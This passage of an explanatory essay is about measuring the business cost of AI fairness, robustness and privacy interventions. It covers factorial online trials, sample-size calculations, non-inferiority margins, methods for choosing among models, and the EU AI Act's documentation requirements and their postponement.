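That is too pessimistic about measuring environmental impact. Researchers at JPMorgan and Imperial College London had already scored models on carbon emissions, and McCormack and Bendechache themselves mention counting the arithmetic operations used in training. A trial could record either figure for every version of a model.

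Measuring human oversight requires a new metric, which researchers could probably construct. For example, a bank could slip 200 wrong recommendations into the cases its loan officers review and count how many the officers overrule. It would also have to count the correct recommendations they overrule, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every error.

Accountability is harder to study because the proposed criteria mostly concern the organisation, such as whether an outsider can trace how it reached a decision. If one company runs every version of a model under the same audit rules, all the versions get the same result on those criteria. Researchers would have to compare companies instead, which brings back the problems of the surveys. Effects on society, such as lost jobs or the spread of false news, may appear years later and outside the company, so a trial of one product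 would miss most of them.

### A trial of every combination

Suppose an online shop uses a model to rank its products. It can train the model with or without a fairness intervention, with or without a defence against manipulated inputs, and with or without differential privacy, which makes eight versions. The shop assigns customers to the versions at random, then records every trust metric for each version, along with sales and costs.

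Testing all eight combinations is important because two interventions together may cost a business more or less than the sum of their separate costs. Statisticians call the difference an interaction. If fairness alone lowers the share of visitors who buy something by 0.02 percentage points, privacy alone also lowers it by 0.02, and both together lower it by 0.09, the interaction is 0.05 points, which separate trials of fairness and privacy would not detect.

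The number of customers that the shop needs in each of two groups is roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of visitors who buy (the conversion rate) and $d$ is the smallest change the shop wants to detect. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To detect a fall from 5.00% to 4.95%, $p$ is 0.05 and $d$ is 0.0005, so $n$ is about 3 million.

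The shop therefore needs about 6 million customers to test one intervention. The same 6 million can test all three, because half of them see a version with the fairness intervention, half see one with the defence and half see one with privacy.

Detecting an interaction between two interventions takes four times as many customers as detecting an effect of the same size from one intervention. The shop has to compare four groups (neither intervention, only the first, only the second, and both). Each group's average comes from half as many customers, which doubles its variance. Combining four averages instead of two doubles the variance of the result again.

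| Change in conversion rate | Fall in sales, if orders stay the same size | Customers needed to test each intervention | Customers needed to test an interaction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00% → 4.50% | 10% | 61,000 | 243,000 |
| 5.00% → 4.90% | 2% | 1.5 million | 6.1 million |
| 5.00% → 4.95% | 1% | 6.1 million | 24.3 million |

Detecting an interaction among all three interventions would take 16 times as many customers as detecting a single effect, or about 97 million for the smallest change. Few companies have that many. A medium-sized shop could settle for detecting a 2% loss, or several shops could run the same trial and pool their results. Pooling would also show whether an interaction found in one shop appears in others.

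Conversion is easier to study than profit because orders vary in size. If the standard deviation of order values equals their average, detecting a 1% fall in revenue per visitor takes about twice as many customers as detecting a 1% fall in conversion. If data on past purchases explain a fifth of the variation between customers, the shop needs a fifth fewer customers.

### What more customers can't fix

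Because training is partly random, two models that the shop builds in the same way can differ in quality. If the shop trains only one model per version, it can't tell the effect of an intervention from this random variation, however many customers it has. It should train several models for each version and divide that version's customers among them.

The trial also has to last through several rounds of retraining. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which methods that reduced bias at first failed to do so in the long term. They also mention an earlier survey, which found that 115 of 127 studies used only stored data and did not update the model. During the trial, each version should learn only from its own customers. If all eight learned from everyone's purchases, they would influence each other and the differences between them would shrink.

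If users compete with each other, as job seekers do, the company may have to assign whole cities to a version. This takes far more users because people in the same city resemble each other. Even with a correlation of only 0.0001 between them, a trial with 100,000 users in each city needs about 11 times as many users as one that assigns people individually.

The most serious problem is detecting losses in small groups. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises developers to consider several aspects of identity together, such as age and ethnicity, but warns that each added aspect leaves fewer people in every group. If a group makes up 5% of customers, the shop needs 20 times as many customers in its trial, about 122 million instead of 6.1 million, to detect a fall of 0.05 points within that group. With 6.1 million, the smallest fall it could reliably detect in the group is 0.22 points,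 or 4.5% of the group's purchases. A trial large enough to reassure the shop about its total sales could therefore miss a substantial fall in purchases by a minority.

### Margins set in advance

A company deciding whether to adopt an intervention needs to know whether it could have reduced sales by more than the company will accept. An ordinary test checks only whether the intervention changed sales. In a non-inferiority test, the company sets that limit, called the margin, before it sees the results. The intervention passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in sales lies above the margin.

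Suppose the shop will accept a fall of up to 0.05 percentage points in its conversion rate. These are three possible results:

| Customers in each group | Estimated change (points) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | −0.01 | −0.120 to +0.100 | The trial was too small to tell |
| 3 million | −0.01 | −0.045 to +0.025 | Any loss is acceptable |
| 12 million | −0.02 | −0.037 to −0.003 | There is a loss, but an acceptable one |

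An ordinary test would show no significant change in the first two rows and a significant loss in the third. The danger is in the first row, where a company could announce that fairness cost it nothing when it might have lost 2.4% of its sales. LinkedIn's recruiter test found no significant change in messages, but it also could not rule out a small loss.

The trust metrics need margins too. The shop might allow robust accuracy to fall by at most 2 points and any group's error rate to rise by at most 1 point. It could then report a joint gain if at least two trust metrics improve and no other metric worsens by more than its margin.

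Requiring a model to pass several tests makes a trial more likely to reject a good model. If a model is harmless on five outcomes and each test has an 80% chance of confirming this, the chance that all five do so is 33%, assuming the tests are independent. To raise that chance to 80%, each test needs about 1.7 times as much data. A company that plans its trial around sales alone will probably find the results on the other outcomes inconclusive.

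The company should publish the margins and the list of outcomes before the trial starts, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. Otherwise it could choose a margin that lets the version it prefers pass, or leave a trial unreported if trustworthiness reduced sales. Companies have little reason to make this commitment alone, so a regulator or an industry group might have to ask for it.

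### Rare losses

Lawsuits, fines and large data leaks are rare, and each affects the whole company, so researchers have to compare companies over many years to measure how an intervention changes the risk.

Suppose 2% of companies suffer such a loss each year, and a set of trust measures would halve the rate to 1%. With $p$ set at the midpoint of 1.5% and $d$ at 1 percentage point, the same formula gives about 2,400 company-years per group. Researchers would have to follow 240 companies with the measures and 240 without them for ten years.

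No single company can collect these data, but insurers or regulators might. They would need each company's model scores from before the loss, since companies tend to improve their models after a scandal. They would also need the size of each loss, because one very large fine could outweigh dozens of small ones.

Researchers can hardly assign better models to companies at random, so if companies with better models face fewer lawsuits, good management might explain both. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying a company before and after a new law forces it to change its models, and comparing it with similar companies that the law doesn't yet cover. The result would still be less certain than a trial's, and a company would have to combine it with trial results to estimate the full effect on profit.

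### Choosing a model from the results

Even a perfect trial wouldn't show which model to use if the most profitable one is not also the fairest and most robust. This invented example has four models:

| Model | Profit | Gap in error rates | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Q | 97 | 0.08 | 55% |
| R | 94 | 0.09 | 72% |
| S | 88 | 0.04 | 74% |

A weighted sum puts a price on each metric. Suppose the company would give up 0.5 units of profit to reduce the gap by 0.01. Q has the highest total if the company would also give up 0.1 units for each point of robust accuracy, but R does if it would give up 0.3. The method always produces a winner, but the company may have little basis for choosing the prices that determine it.

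Giving every metric the same weight is still a choice about priorities. Three of the eight metrics in the *DecodingTrust* benchmark concern robustness, so equal weights make robustness count three times as much as privacy. When Steinle gave those three metrics 60% of the weight, GPT-4 came first by only 0.1 points out of 100, so a small error in the scores could have changed the order.

With thresholds, high profit can't make up for a failure on another metric, as it can in a weighted sum. If the company requires a gap of at most 0.10 and a robust accuracy of at least 70%, only R and S qualify, and it picks R because R earns more. But even a narrow miss rules a model out. If the limit on the gap were 0.08, R would fail by 0.01, and the company would have to use S and give up 6 more units of profit. Thresholds also give the company no reason to do better than they require.

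Some limits are hard to express as a price. CSIRO advises against randomly changing some predictions to correct bias in clinical tasks, such as scoring how ill patients are. This method might score well in a weighted sum if it narrowed the gap between groups enough, but a doctor couldn't give the affected patients a justification for the random changes.

The company could instead publish the Pareto frontier, as Kozodoi and colleagues did for credit scoring, so that readers can see what has to be given up for each improvement. This option hides the least, but the company would still have to choose a model, since all four in the table are on the frontier.

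These methods work best together. Thresholds can remove the unacceptable models, a published frontier can show the choices that remain, and the company can state the prices it used to choose among them. It should fix the prices before the trial, for the same reason it fixes the margins.

Different people should set the thresholds and choose the final model. The company receives the profit, while other people bear much of the harm from a model that is unfair or leaks data, so the company has a reason to give that harm too little weight. Regulators are better placed to set the thresholds, after hearing from the people the model affects. McCormack and Bendechache want regulators to set them sector by sector, because a medical device and a credit-scoring model need different limits. The company can reasonably choose among the models that pass, since it knows its costs and customers best.

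Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* that the balance should depend on an application's purpose, not the technology behind it. A bank that uses a language model to assess loans should therefore meet the same fairness threshold as one that uses decision trees, though the two banks may pay very different amounts to meet it.

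### What the EU will require companies to record

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation, which could become a source of data on trade-offs. High-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, the part of the Act that lists what the documentation must contain, includes these items:

- what the system is designed to optimise for
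- decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to comply with the Act
- the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects, and why its performance metrics suit the system
- accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the computing resources used to develop, train and test the system

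No provider has to comply with these documentation duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also simplifies the documentation for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

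The records will leave out much of what a study of profit needs. Providers have to explain only the trade-offs they make to meet the Act's requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A bank might have to record that it accepted lower accuracy for greater robustness, but not how the choice affected its profit. It could also describe the decision in one sentence and give no figures for the models it rejected. Most recommender systems and advertising platforms, which have produced much of the evidence from live trials, don't count as high-risk, so the duty doesn't apply to them.

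Two banks may also report metrics that nobody can compare. The EU has asked standards bodies to write detailed technical standards for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Access to the documentation is another obstacle. Public bodies that enforce laws on fundamental rights may obtain it through the authority that supervises the market, if they need it for their work. The provision that allows this does not cover academic researchers. An equality body could perhaps study how lenders handle trade-offs and publish totals that don't identify any company.

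Measuring fairness also requires data on people's ethnicity, health or religion, which EU privacy law restricts. The 2026 regulation allows companies to use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They may not pass the data on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A company could therefore measure gaps between groups in its own models, but it couldn't give outside researchers individual records collected under this rule or keep them indefinitely to study rare losses. It could keep and share totals for each group if they don't identify anyone.

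The delay may help researchers by letting them compare lending models released shortly before 2 December 2027 with similar ones released shortly after, which will have to meet the new requirements. But companies know the date and may rush out their least compliant models before it, so the two sets of models could differ for reasons other than the law. To allow for this, researchers would need to start collecting data on trust metrics and profits well before the deadline, while companies do not yet have to record them.
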